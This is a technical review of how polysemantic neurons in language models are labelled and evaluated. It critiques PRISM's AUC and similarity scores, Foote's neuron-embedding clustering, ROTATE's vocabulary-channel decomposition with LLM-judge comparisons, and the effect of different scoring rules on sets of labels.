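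But the AUC would fall in this way even if every label were perfect. Suppose the new texts for a label activate the neuron as much as the exemplars the label was based on, and the controls are spread evenly over the activation range. A perfect label for the top quarter would then score about 0.88, since its texts would activate the neuron more strongly than all the controls in the lower three quarters and half of those in the top quarter. Perfect labels for the next three quarters would score 0.63, 0.38 and 0.13. The AUC is higher for labels whose texts activate the neuron more strongly, so it can't show whether a label for moderate activations is correct. A better test would check whether the new texts' activations fall within the range the label is meant to describe.

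If a label for negative activations is correct, texts written to match it should activate the neuron less than almost all the controls do, so its AUC should be close to 0. Researchers could write new texts for both of a neuron's labels in Transluce's database and check whether the positive label scores near 1 and the negative one near 0. Two labels with the same meaning could not produce both results. Averaging over 512 tokens would still hide activations on single words, so it would be better to use each text's most positive or most negative activation.

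### Similarity between labels as a measure of polysemanticity

PRISM's polysemanticity score measures how similar a neuron's five labels are to each other. It is the average cosine similarity between the labels' sentence embeddings, taken over all pairs. A low score is meant to indicate a polysemantic neuron, and a high score a monosemantic one.

Labels drawn at random from different neurons were notably less similar to each other than a neuron's own five labels. This is a useful check, but the similarity score depends on the labels being right. In Llama, where the average label did no better than guessing, a low score could just mean that all five labels were wrong.

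Some of the published labels are lists of unrelated things. One for GPT-2 XL includes the health benefits of avocado, colour-testing tools, teriyaki chicken wings and baking trout. Gemini seems to have found no common pattern in this group of texts and described them one by one. Such a label will lower the similarity score and make the neuron look more polysemantic, whether or not the neuron responds to any of these subjects.

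Labels with different wording can also reflect a single meaning. The researchers' instructions for a human study include a sample set of five labels. Three mention exclusivity, a fourth mentions "something only happening once", and the fifth is about the duration of contracts, bans or investments. All five might come from a neuron that responds to the word "only". The prompt forbids quoting words, so the labels describe the contexts in which the word appears. The sample answer rates their similarity at just 6 out of 10.

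In the human study, seven paid students who had no part in the project looked at eight examples from several models, each with five groups of 20 texts. They wrote a label for each group and then rated how similar the five labels were. The study took them 140 minutes on average. PRISM gave one GPT-2 XL neuron a score of 0.38, and the participants gave it 0.40. Two other examples were features from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger number of rarely active features. PRISM rated both features as highly monosemantic, and their average human ratings were 0.90 and 0.80.

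These results suggest that the similarity score roughly matches human judgement, at least for clear cases. But the participants saw texts that PRISM had already divided into groups. They could confirm that the groups were about different things, but not that those differences affect the neuron's activation. If a neuron responds to "only" and the clustering separates news from recipes, people will also write different labels for the two groups.

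The scores showed no consistent trend across layers, which is another reason to doubt Liu and colleagues' suggestion that polysemanticity increases with depth.

The fixed number of groups is also a problem, because a neuron gets five labels whether it has one meaning or twelve. *SPICE* lists a fixed number of clusters among the limitations of earlier work on image networks. In *DPMI*, Gupta and Kumar propose an index that estimates the number of groups from the data and combines that number with a measure of how far apart the groups are. The index doesn't compare labels, so a badly worded label can't affect it. In a toy benchmark, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the known degree of polysemanticity.

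### Grouping texts by what the neuron reads

PRISM's sentence embeddings summarize a whole text and are the same for every neuron, so they contain no information about which token activated the neuron or what its weights detect. NeuronScope's clustering has a similar weakness because it groups sentences that describe the texts.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, grouped texts by the information that a particular neuron takes from them. For each text, the method uses the token with the highest activation. It takes the list of numbers **h** that enters the MLP at that token and multiplies each number by the neuron's matching input weight in **w**:

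$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h}\odot\mathbf{w}$$

The result, **e**, is the neuron embedding. Its entries sum to the neuron's pre-activation, apart from a constant, so they show how much each part of the input contributed. Two texts can produce the same activation through completely different entries, which the sum alone would not show.

The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their neuron embeddings. The clustering starts with each text in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until the remaining groups are more than 0.5 apart. The number of groups can therefore differ between neurons, but it still depends on the threshold, as in O'Mahony and colleagues' work on image neurons.

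The two kinds of embedding can lead to different groups. Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to number words and to surnames, and that four numbers represent each text. The first two encode the text's subject, finance or cooking, and the last two encode whether the active token is a number word or a surname. The subject values are larger, as they probably would be in an embedding of a whole text. The neuron's weights are (0.1, 0.1, 2, 2), so the subject barely affects its activation.

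| Text | Representation | Neuron embedding | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, "twelve" | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (0.3, 0, 2, 0) | 2.3 |
| Recipe, "twelve" | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 0.3, 2, 0) | 2.3 |
| Finance, "Smith" | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (0.3, 0, 0, 2) | 2.3 |
| Recipe, "Smith" | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 0.3, 0, 2) | 2.3 |

With the original representations, the two finance texts are 0.10 apart, while the two texts with "twelve" are 0.90 apart. The method would put the finance texts in one group and the recipes in another, and an explainer might label the groups "financial news" and "cooking". Both labels would be wrong, because a finance text with no number words or surnames would hardly activate the neuron. With the neuron embeddings, the two texts with "twelve" are 0.02 apart and the two finance texts are 0.98 apart, so the groups are number words and surnames, the neuron's two meanings.

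Foote applied the method to every neuron in GPT-2 Small, using 10,000 web texts. For each neuron, Foote kept up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its highest known activation, taking the first 100 found rather than the top 100 to include more variety. One neuron in layer 7 had six groups, two of which were about numbers of events, so a threshold of 0.5 can split one broad meaning into narrower ones.

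Another neuron had two patterns, one with almost 50 times as many examples as the other. An explainer that read 20 of these examples at random would have about a 67% chance of seeing none from the rarer pattern. PRISM might miss that pattern too. About 20 of its 1,000 texts would show it, and k-means would put them in their own group only if their subjects also differed from those of the other texts.

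Foote tested whether the neuron's weights help by comparing neuron embeddings with the unweighted lists **h**. With the weights, the typical distance within a group fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. This doesn't prove that the groups are closer to the neuron's real meanings. If a neuron has a few very large weights, the matching entries will dominate every comparison, which could produce neat groups on its own. Repeating the clustering with the weights shuffled would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

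The formula also assumes that a neuron has one set of input weights. A gated neuron has two, so it would need two neuron embeddings, one for the gate reading, which would group texts by what opened the gate, and one for the input reading, which would group them by what determined the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze's example of neuron 9634 suggests that both could matter, but Foote tested only GPT-2 Small, whose neurons have no gate.

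Foote didn't label the groups or test labels on new text, and the comparison didn't include sentence embeddings. Researchers could fill this gap with PRISM's test by grouping the same neuron's texts with Foote's method and with sentence embeddings, having the same model label each group, and comparing the average AUC of the two sets of labels. In the example above, new texts full of number words would activate the neuron whatever their subject, but new texts about finance would activate it only if they contained number words or surnames.

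## Labels built from weights, tested by ablation and by a judge

Foote used a neuron's weights to sort texts into groups. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, April 2026) divides the weights themselves. Its method, ROTATE, looks for up to 50 vocabulary channels in each set of a neuron's weights without running the model on any text. A language model then labels each channel and merges these labels into two for the neuron, one for positive activations and one for negative activations.

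### Searching the weights for groups of words

Each set of a neuron's weights, **w**, is as long as the list that represents a token. ROTATE can therefore multiply it by **U**, the table that the model uses to convert its final list into next-token scores:

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{w}\mathbf{U}$$

The result is one score per vocabulary token, or 256,000 scores in Gemma 2 2B. For the output weights, a high score means that a positive activation promotes the token. For the gate or input weights, it suggests that text related to the token raises the value the neuron computes with those weights. This inference holds only if the layer represents words roughly as **U** does, which is truer of some layers than others.

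ROTATE assumes that a direction with a single meaning will give a few tokens extreme scores and leave the rest near the average. Kurtosis measures how far a set of scores has this shape:

$$\text{Kurt}(\mathbf{z})=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4-3$$

Here *V* is the number of tokens, *μ* is the average score and *σ* is the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If 10 of 1,000 tokens score 5 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If 500 tokens score 5 instead, it is −2.

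To check the assumption, Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons with neurons from the same layers that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The typical single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This comparison is slightly circular, because the single-concept neurons have clear patterns in the same vocabulary scores that kurtosis summarizes. They also found that kurtosis is near zero before training and rises sharply early on, so it reflects something the model learns.

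Most neurons mix meanings and have a lower kurtosis, so ROTATE searches for a different direction, **v**, that has a high kurtosis but still resembles **w**. It does this by minimizing a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda\,\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(\mathbf{v}\mathbf{U})\big)+1-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The logarithmic term falls as the kurtosis rises. The other term is one minus the cosine between **w** and **v**, which is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. *λ* controls the trade-off between higher kurtosis and similarity between **w** and **v**.

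The search produces **v** by reflecting **w** in a mirror whose angle it adjusts step by step, although the method is named for rotation. A reflection preserves a vector's length, and a single one can turn **w** into any other vector of the same length. This explains why the researchers gained nothing by combining two reflections into a true rotation.

Each search finds one channel. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis, and searches again. Without masking, 20 searches kept finding almost the same channel and together accounted for 19% of the length of the neuron's weights, compared with 78% with masking. But a masked word can't help define a later channel. If a neuron responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about finance, the word may count only towards whichever channel is found first.

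The search takes fairly little compute. By one of the paper's figures, finding 50 channels for one set of weights takes 6.7 hours per layer of Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. Another figure implies about 26 hours. All 32 layers would therefore take between 9 and 35 days. PRISM would need nearly eight years, although that figure includes writing the labels.

### Whether the channels belong to the neuron

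The researchers ran ROTATE four times on the same 50 neurons, each time from a different random starting point. Matching channels from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 and shared most of their top tokens, so the results depend little on the starting point.

Even a stable search could find word groups that reflect the vocabulary more than the neuron. With the best settings from the researchers' parameter search, two channels from the same neuron had an average absolute cosine of 0.22. Channels that differ this much from each other can have an average cosine of at most about 0.5 with the neuron's weights, an angle of 60 degrees, so a typical channel differs considerably from the neuron.

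The top tokens raise the same doubt. For 20 neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the neuron's own vocabulary scores. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 or so expected from randomly chosen tokens. They take the median as evidence that ROTATE finds words that a direct reading of the weights would miss, but the search may also be adding words that the neuron barely responds to. We can't tell from the median alone, because a mixture of words from the top and bottom of the neuron's list would also give a middling rank. A useful control would be to run ROTATE on random vectors and count the neat groups of words it finds.

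The tests below give some evidence that the channels relate to the neuron, but they don't show how much of a channel comes from the neuron and how much from the search.

### From 50 channels to two labels

Unlike the search, the labelling requires text. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes a label for each channel from the channel's top 50 tokens and up to five texts that align strongly with it. These texts come from a 2-million-token sample of the Pile, a large public text collection.

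To label a gated neuron, ROTATE uses the first 25 channels from the gate weights and the first 25 from the input weights. The input reading usually decides the activation's sign, so the method sorts the input-weight channels by their skewness:

$$\text{Skew}(\mathbf{z})=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

If 10 of 1,000 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the skewness is about +9.8. If the ten score −5 instead, it is about −9.8. A channel with positive skewness has its distinctive words at the positive end, so text related to those words should raise the input reading. If the skewness is negative, the distinctive words are at the negative end, and text related to them should lower the reading.

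Gate channels affect whether the neuron responds at all, so ROTATE uses all of them for both labels. Gemini writes the positive label from the gate channels and the positively skewed input channels, and the negative label from the gate channels and the negatively skewed ones. Each label can have at most 50 words. ROTATE splits a neuron into dozens of parts and then merges them into two labels, so each label often lists several themes.

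The strongest positive activations of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, up to 2.76, are on technical text about negation and polarity, such as comparison operators in code and the rule that subtracting *y* is the same as adding −*y*. Its strongest negative activation, −4.53, is on "Still, it wasn't until 1817 that the city".

For positive activations, a gate channel with the top token "negative" opens the gate, and an input channel with the tokens "negative" and "positive" makes the input reading positive. For negative activations, the gate and input weights each have a channel for "until", and text with "until" makes the input reading negative. Through the output weights, a positive activation promotes "negative" and "positive", closing brackets in code, and dashes. A negative activation reverses the output, promoting "wasn't", "didn't", words for "until" in several languages, and "wait".

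Two labels suit this neuron well because they describe different inputs and different effects on the output. The two sides may still have something in common, since "negative" and "wasn't" both concern negation. The researchers chose the neuron as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that most neurons divide this clearly.

### A direct test of splitting by polarity

Avrahamy and colleagues also tested whether splitting the input channels gives better labels than using them all. They took 20 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, for each, 50 of the 1,000 texts with the strongest activations. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged which of two labels better explained the neuron's activation on a text. The table shows how often each version won against the others.

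| Channels used to write the label | Positive activations | Negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| All gate channels, input channels with the matching skewness | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| All gate channels, all input channels | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| Positively skewed gate channels, all input channels | 31.7% | – |

Split labels won more often than unsplit labels for both positive and negative activations. The difference is large for positive activations, but the result for negative activations is much less certain. The percentages fit counts out of 60 for positive activations and 40 for negative ones, so the researchers seem to have counted results per neuron rather than per text. If so, split labels won 23 of the 40 negative comparisons and unsplit labels won 15, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

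It is also unclear why splitting helped. Each split label covers fewer channels, so it can describe each one more fully in the same number of words. Splitting the input channels in half at random might therefore have helped too. The judge could test this by comparing the positive and negative labels on texts with positive activations. If it chose the negative label about as often as the positive one, the benefit would be unrelated to polarity.

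The researchers ran a similar comparison for labels based on exemplars. One version was a single combined label written from 20 top texts. The other had separate positive and negative labels, and its explainer also saw the top vocabulary tokens for the neuron's gate and input weights. The separate labels won more often for positive activations (67.5% to 57.5%), but the combined label won more often for negative ones (61.8% to 47.1%). Because the versions differed in two ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of splitting the label.

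### Testing the channel labels on text

Before merging the channel labels, Avrahamy and colleagues tested them in two ways on 100 random neurons from each of four layers. In one test, which resembles PRISM's, a language model wrote 40 sentences to fit a gate channel's label and 40 unrelated sentences, and the researchers recorded the neuron's highest activation in each. A label passed if these activations were significantly higher on average for the matching sentences than for the unrelated ones. The researchers define "faithfulness" as the share of labels that passed.

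The other test measures whether the labels cover the texts that activate the neuron. For each neuron, the researchers took 100 of its 1,000 most activating texts and found the channel that aligned best with each text. They then gave a judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the text with its most active token marked, along with the best-aligned channel's label and four labels from other neurons' channels. A judge picking at random would choose the right label 20% of the time.

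As a baseline, the researchers also decomposed the weights using sparse autoencoder features. The table gives the better of two versions of this baseline for each test.

| Layer | Labels that passed: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random | Correct matches: ROTATE | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
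| Gemma 2 2B, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE clearly beat the random baseline in every layer, which is good evidence that its channels contain information about the neuron. But the sentence test is easy to pass. With 40 sentences on each side, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations is enough, which would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.60 if both sets of activations were normally distributed. About 5% of labels should pass by chance at this significance level, but the random baseline's pass rate was 17% to 25%, so something other than the label's meaning must be helping labels pass. Sentences written around any specific theme may contain more distinctive words than the unrelated sentences do.

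The test may reject some correct labels. For example, one gate channel in the paper has "school" as its top token but lowers the gate reading on text about schools. Sentences about schools should then activate the neuron less than other sentences, so a correct label would fail.

The matching test is harder to interpret because the judge could get some answers right by guessing. If the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognize the right label, it recognized the label between 36% and 50% of the time. The researchers conclude that the channels cover most of the neuron's top activations, but that is too generous after accounting for guessing.

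The way the test picks the right answer is also a problem. ROTATE's channels are groups of related words, and a neuron has up to 50 of them. For a text with a high activation on "until", one of these may well concern time or grammar even if it has little to do with why the neuron responded. The 20% baseline doesn't account for picking the best-aligned channel from so many. A fairer baseline would take another neuron's 50 channels, find the one that best aligns with the text, and measure how often the judge matches that channel's label to the text. The number of channels also favours ROTATE over the autoencoders, which had only 15 features per neuron.

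Most importantly for multiple labels, all the wrong options come from other neurons. In the paper's sample question for neuron 9005, the text contains "wasn't" and the right label mentions negation, while the wrong labels are about riding, obeying instructions, software and scheduling. A judge could answer correctly with only a vague idea of what neuron 9005 responds to. Testing whether the labels separate the neuron's own meanings would require wrong options from the same neuron. If it had three labels about negation in slightly different words, the judge would then have to guess among them.

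The four layers in the table are also favourable cases, because the researchers chose layers whose representations align well with the vocabulary. In five other layers, 43% to 50% of labels passed the sentence test, and the judge matched 36% to 44% of texts correctly. ROTATE can only find meanings that correspond to groups of words. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it misses functions such as tracking a token's position or adjusting the model's confidence. A neuron with one meaning about words and another about position would therefore appear to have only the word meaning.

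### Removing one channel at a time

If a channel is responsible for one of a neuron's meanings, removing it should weaken the neuron's response to that meaning and leave the others alone. Avrahamy and colleagues test this by ablation, which here means subtracting the channel from the weights. With **v** scaled to a length of 1, the new weights are

$$\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

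They report that removing a channel from the gate weights lowered the neuron's activation on that channel's texts but left it close to its original level on other channels' texts.

This result is partly a matter of arithmetic. If **x** is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, the gate reading after the ablation is

$$\mathbf{w}'\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

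Removing a channel therefore lowers the gate reading by the channel's alignment with the weights times its alignment with the text. The search favours channels that align positively with the weights, and each text is assigned to the channel that aligns with it best. Suppose the reading is 3 and two channels each have an alignment of 0.4 with the weights. If their alignments with the text are 5 and 0.5, removing the better-aligned channel lowers the reading to 1, while removing the other lowers it only to 2.8. This difference would appear even if neither channel had a meaning recognizable to a person.

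The ablation shows that a channel contributes to the neuron's response, but it isn't good evidence that the channel's label explains that contribution. A better test would be to write new sentences for each of the neuron's labels, remove one channel, and check whether the sentences for that channel's label lose more activation than the sentences for the other labels. Two labels with the same meaning would fail this test, because their sentences would lose about the same amount.

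For the output weights, the researchers used Patchscopes. They gave the model a prompt with examples of repeated words, such as "cat" followed by "cat", then replaced the next word's representation with the neuron's output weights, scaled by a factor of 400. The model tends to generate words related to the inserted representation. For each channel, the researchers counted how many of the generated words were among that channel's top 50 tokens.

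On average, removing a channel reduced the share of its own words by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron increased that share by 14% to 24%. In neuron 9005, for example, removing the channel for "wasn't" and "didn't" reduced the share of such words from about 18% to about 2%.

This is more convincing than the test on the gate weights, because the model has to turn the altered weights into words. But the effects varied widely around the averages. When the researchers removed a different channel, the standard deviation of the change was 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one channel often had a large effect on another's words. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that each channel independently controls its concept, which seems too strong given this spread. The test also has the model interpret the weights alone, at a scale of 400, whereas in ordinary text the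 neuron's activation might be 3 and its output is mixed with that of thousands of other neurons.

### The comparison with Transluce's labels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the merged labels on 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, comparing them with the polarity labels that Choi and colleagues had written from top exemplars and selected by simulation score. They gave Gemini 3 Flash a text that activated the neuron, with the active tokens marked, and had it choose which of two labels explained the activation better. They ran each comparison twice, with the label order swapped, and counted the result as a tie unless both choices agreed.

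ROTATE's labels won in nearly all of the comparisons. Their largest margins were on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of the time. Labels that describe only the top few texts fit this range less well, a weakness that Choi and colleagues had noticed themselves.

The choice of texts probably helped ROTATE somewhat. The texts ranked 100th to 500th came from the Pile, as did the texts used to label ROTATE's channels, while Transluce had used chat conversations and other web pages. The researchers therefore also ran the comparison on web texts from Transluce's test set, and ROTATE still did well.

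A second rival method gave its explainer 20 top texts from the Pile together with the top vocabulary tokens for the neuron's weights. ROTATE and this method almost tied on the 100 most activating texts, but ROTATE won more clearly on the texts ranked 100th to 500th and on the web texts. These results suggest that ROTATE's advantage is mainly in coverage, and that a few good exemplars describe a neuron's strongest activations about as well as 50 channels do.

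The researchers checked the judge against three graduate students in language processing, who each judged 50 of the same comparisons without knowing which method had written which label. They used a procedure from Calderon, Reichart and Dror's *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It leaves out one person at a time and tests whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least as often as the person left out. The model did so in 89.7% of cases, and the equivalent figure for the people was 88.5%.

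The procedure also gives a winning rate, the share of people whom the model significantly outperforms after an allowance for being cheaper. A model passes at 0.5 or above, and this judge beat all three students. Because the allowance was 0.15, the judge could have passed while agreeing with the others somewhat less often than the students did. The winning rate can also be uninformative if each person judges only a few items, which is why *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) set it aside in a study where 288 people each rated ten pairs. This is less of a problem here, with 50 items per person, and the agreement figures lead to the same conclusion.

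The check is good evidence that the judge applied its instructions much as people would. It can't show that the instructions were right, because the students followed the same ones.

### The rule about extra themes

According to those instructions, a label should win if at least one of its themes correctly explains the highlighted text, and the judge should not penalize it for covering other themes. This rule seems sensible because each comparison uses only one text, and a neuron with five meanings will usually show just one of them there. If the judge penalized a label for including the other four, a complete label would lose to one that described only the meaning in that text. The researchers wanted labels that cover more than a neuron's strongest activations, so they needed a rule that doesn't penalize broad labels. They also told the judge not to prefer a label for being longer or more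 detailed.

The drawback is that a false theme never counts against a label, because the judge sees only texts that activate the neuron. EleutherAI describes labels that are too broad as having high recall but low precision, meaning that they cover the neuron's activations but also many texts that don't activate it. This comparison rewards their high recall without penalizing their low precision.

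A longer list of themes could often win by chance. Suppose one label lists ten themes and another lists two, all unrelated to the neuron, and each theme has a 10% chance of seeming to fit any given text. The list of ten will have at least one theme that seems to fit for 65% of texts, and the list of two for 19%. Under the judge's rule, the longer list would win 53% of comparisons, lose 7% and tie the rest. The real labels aren't this bad, since ROTATE's channels passed the sentence test more often than random ones. But a win rate of 63% to 69% is less impressive when a worthless list could win 53% of comparisons.

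The published examples suggest that this happens. For neuron 496 in layer 12, ROTATE's label lists the word "the", workplace interactions, code overrides, resilience, philosophical concepts, logins, cardinal directions, women's names and several other themes. This label won on a text about a cruise ship's dining room in which the active words were "in the". Only the mention of "the" clearly fits. Transluce's label, "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation", doesn't seem to describe the neuron well either, so ROTATE may have deserved to win. But the judge's verdict doesn't show whether the other themes in ROTATE's label are correct.

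In another example, ROTATE's label for neuron 6946 in layer 22 is mostly about sleep and dreaming but ends with code for filtering arrays. The rival label, from the method that combined exemplars with vocabulary tokens, is also mostly about sleep. ROTATE's label won on a piece of C++ code that returns a host name. The code doesn't filter an array, but only ROTATE's label mentioned code.

Some of ROTATE's wins against the method that combined exemplars with vocabulary tokens may come from its labeling prompt and not from the weights. Both methods had a limit of 50 words, but only ROTATE's prompt asked Gemini to mention the neuron's diverse features. Giving both methods the same request would show how much of the difference remains.

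A long list can also miss the most important concept. Neuron 2241 in layer 18 responds strongly to "poem" in a sentence that defines the English prose poem. Transluce's label is "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation". ROTATE's label covers code, configuration files, numerical identifiers, compound words, authorship, word fragments such as "ug" and "ac", suffixes, addition, pieces of Slavic words, and spoilers and coupons. None of these mentions poetry, so ROTATE lost. Under the judge's rule, adding "poetry" to the list would have avoided the loss, though a reader would still have had little idea which texts activate the neuron.

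## How scoring rules treat a set of labels, and whether the methods agree

When a neuron has several labels, researchers can get a single score by taking the best label's score, averaging the scores of all the labels, or testing the labels together. The same labels can score well under one rule and poorly under another. An invented neuron makes the differences easier to see, because we know exactly what it responds to.

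### One neuron under five rules

Suppose a test text has 40 tokens. Ten show concept A, ten others show concept B, and the remaining 20 show neither. The neuron's activation is 10 on tokens that show either concept and 0 on the rest. A simulator follows each label perfectly, so it predicts 10 wherever the label fits and 0 everywhere else.

The label "A" has a correlation of 0.58 with the neuron's activations because it misses half of the active tokens. "B" scores the same, and "A or B" scores 1. A false label that fits five of the inactive tokens and none of the active ones scores −0.38.

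The table applies five scoring rules to sets of these labels:

- The best and average scores use each label's separate correlation.
- The combined score takes the highest prediction from any label at each token, then correlates these predictions with the activations.
- The within-cluster scores test each label on its own group of active tokens and the 20 inactive ones, leaving out all other active tokens.
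- The last column gives the share of active tokens that at least one label describes.

| Labels | Best | Average | Combined | Within cluster | Any theme fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 | 50% |
| A; A in other words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1, 1 | 50% |
| A; B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 | 1, 1 | 100% |
| A; B; the false label | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1, 1, −0.25 | 100% |
| "A or B"; "A or B" in other words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 100% |

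The false label's within-cluster score in the table assumes that a method put five of A's tokens in a separate group and mislabelled that group.

The best score only measures whether at least one label is true. It is 0.58 for the first four sets, so it doesn't change if a set misses a meaning, repeats one or includes a false label. Each extra label gives a method another chance at a high score, which is why even labels from other neurons scored fairly well in PRISM's random control.

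The average score measures truth across the whole set, so the false label lowers it to 0.26. But it doesn't measure how many of the neuron's meanings the labels cover, and adding a true label can lower it. If B appeared on only five tokens and 25 were inactive, "A" alone would score 0.75, and adding "B" would lower the average to 0.62. A method could therefore raise its average by leaving out a neuron's rarer meanings.

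The combined score measures both truth and coverage. Adding "B" to "A" raises it from 0.58 to 1, and adding the false label then lowers it to 0.77. The set with the false label still scores higher than "A" alone, so the rule penalizes missing half of the neuron more than including this false label. The penalty depends on how often the false label fits the test text. If it fitted one inactive token instead of five, the combined score would be 0.95.

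Within-cluster scores measure whether each label is true of its own group. They miss any meaning that has no group, so "A" alone gets a perfect score. They also don't measure whether a label fits other groups, so two groups could both have the label "A or B" and score 1 each, although the labels wouldn't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues define NeuronScope's score as a within-cluster score, though they probably tested each label on all of a neuron's scoring texts. Choi and colleagues' separate tests of positive and negative labels work similarly.

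A judge who asks only whether some theme fits, as in ROTATE's comparison, measures only coverage. Under this rule, the false label does not lower the score, and the label "any token" would get 100%.

None of the five rules measures whether a neuron's labels are distinct from each other. A matching test would measure this if its wrong options came from the same neuron. A judge given the labels "A" and "B" could match all 20 active tokens correctly, but a judge given two versions of "A or B" could only guess.

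Labels for the same polarity can differ only in the inputs they describe. The neuron has one row of output weights, so an activation of 10 has the same direct effect on the layer's output whether A or B caused it.

### Why neurons with more meanings score lower

Correlation has another problem when researchers score labels separately. Suppose a neuron has *K* equally common meanings and is active on a share *p* of the test tokens. A perfect label for one meaning then scores

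$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{K-p}}$$

With two meanings and half of the tokens active, this gives the 0.58 above. If the neuron is rarely active, the score is close to 1/√*K*, which is 0.71 for two meanings, 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten. A lower score may therefore mean that the neuron has more meanings rather than worse labels.

This could explain much of the gap between models in NeuronScope's results. Neurons had about 4.9 labels each in Llama, 2.4 in Gemma and 2.3 in Qwen. If these were the true numbers of equally common meanings, perfect labels would score about 0.45 in Llama and 0.65 in the other two models. The actual averages across layers were 0.46 for Llama, 0.61 for Gemma and 0.57 for Qwen. The close match is probably partly luck, since simulators make many mistakes and the labels often overlap. Still, Llama's lower scores are not good evidence that its labels are less accurate.

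PRISM's AUC test mostly avoids this problem. If concepts A and B are both rare in the control texts, new texts about either one will activate the neuron more than almost all the controls do. Both labels can then score close to 1, no matter how many other meanings the neuron has.

### Separate tests for truth and coverage

In 2023, Huang and colleagues avoided combining truth and coverage in one score by testing for two kinds of error. A false positive is text that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron, and a false negative is text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label. The tests give two measures:

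$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that activate the neuron}}$$

For the invented neuron, "A" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it is true but covers only half of the neuron's behaviour. "A", "B" and the false label together have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8. Testing the labels as Huang and colleagues did, with the same number of examples for each, would lower the precision to 0.67, because a third of the examples would fit the false label however rare its subject is in ordinary text.

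OpenAI's best labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an average F1 of 0.56. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels contained information about their neurons, but far too little to predict reliably when those neurons were active.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether groups of neurons with similar labels fitted a concept better. They trained a probe, a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, to detect the concept in each label. With 16 similarly labeled neurons, the F1 rose to 0.73, but with 16 random neurons it reached 0.69. Almost any group of that size apparently contains most of the information, so choosing neurons by label added little.

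Their method counts any positive activation as a response. This was reasonable for GPT-2 XL, but a closed gate in Llama can produce a small positive activation that has little to do with content. To use the same tests on a gated model, researchers would need a higher threshold and separate thresholds for positive and negative activations.

### Testing whether the model uses a concept

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that response, so Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. For example, a model might complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". The researchers would run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record a neuron's activation, and substitute that value for the same neuron's activation in the 2023 run. If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to "2001".

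They tried this on groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or locations. The tasks included converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by simulation score and swapped the activations of a growing share of them. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing at random, but it worked better for numbers.

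The swaps worked much better when the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations correlated well with the relevant words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. But even these groups contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer. These results are strong evidence against using OpenAI's labels to choose which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence about any one label, because a neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone.

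The test would also work poorly on a neuron that mixes meanings. The invented neuron has an activation of 10 on both A and B, so swapping its value between an A text and a B text would change nothing. This neuron alone gives later layers no way to distinguish the two concepts, even though both labels are correct. A swap between A and an inactive text would at least show whether the activation has any effect.

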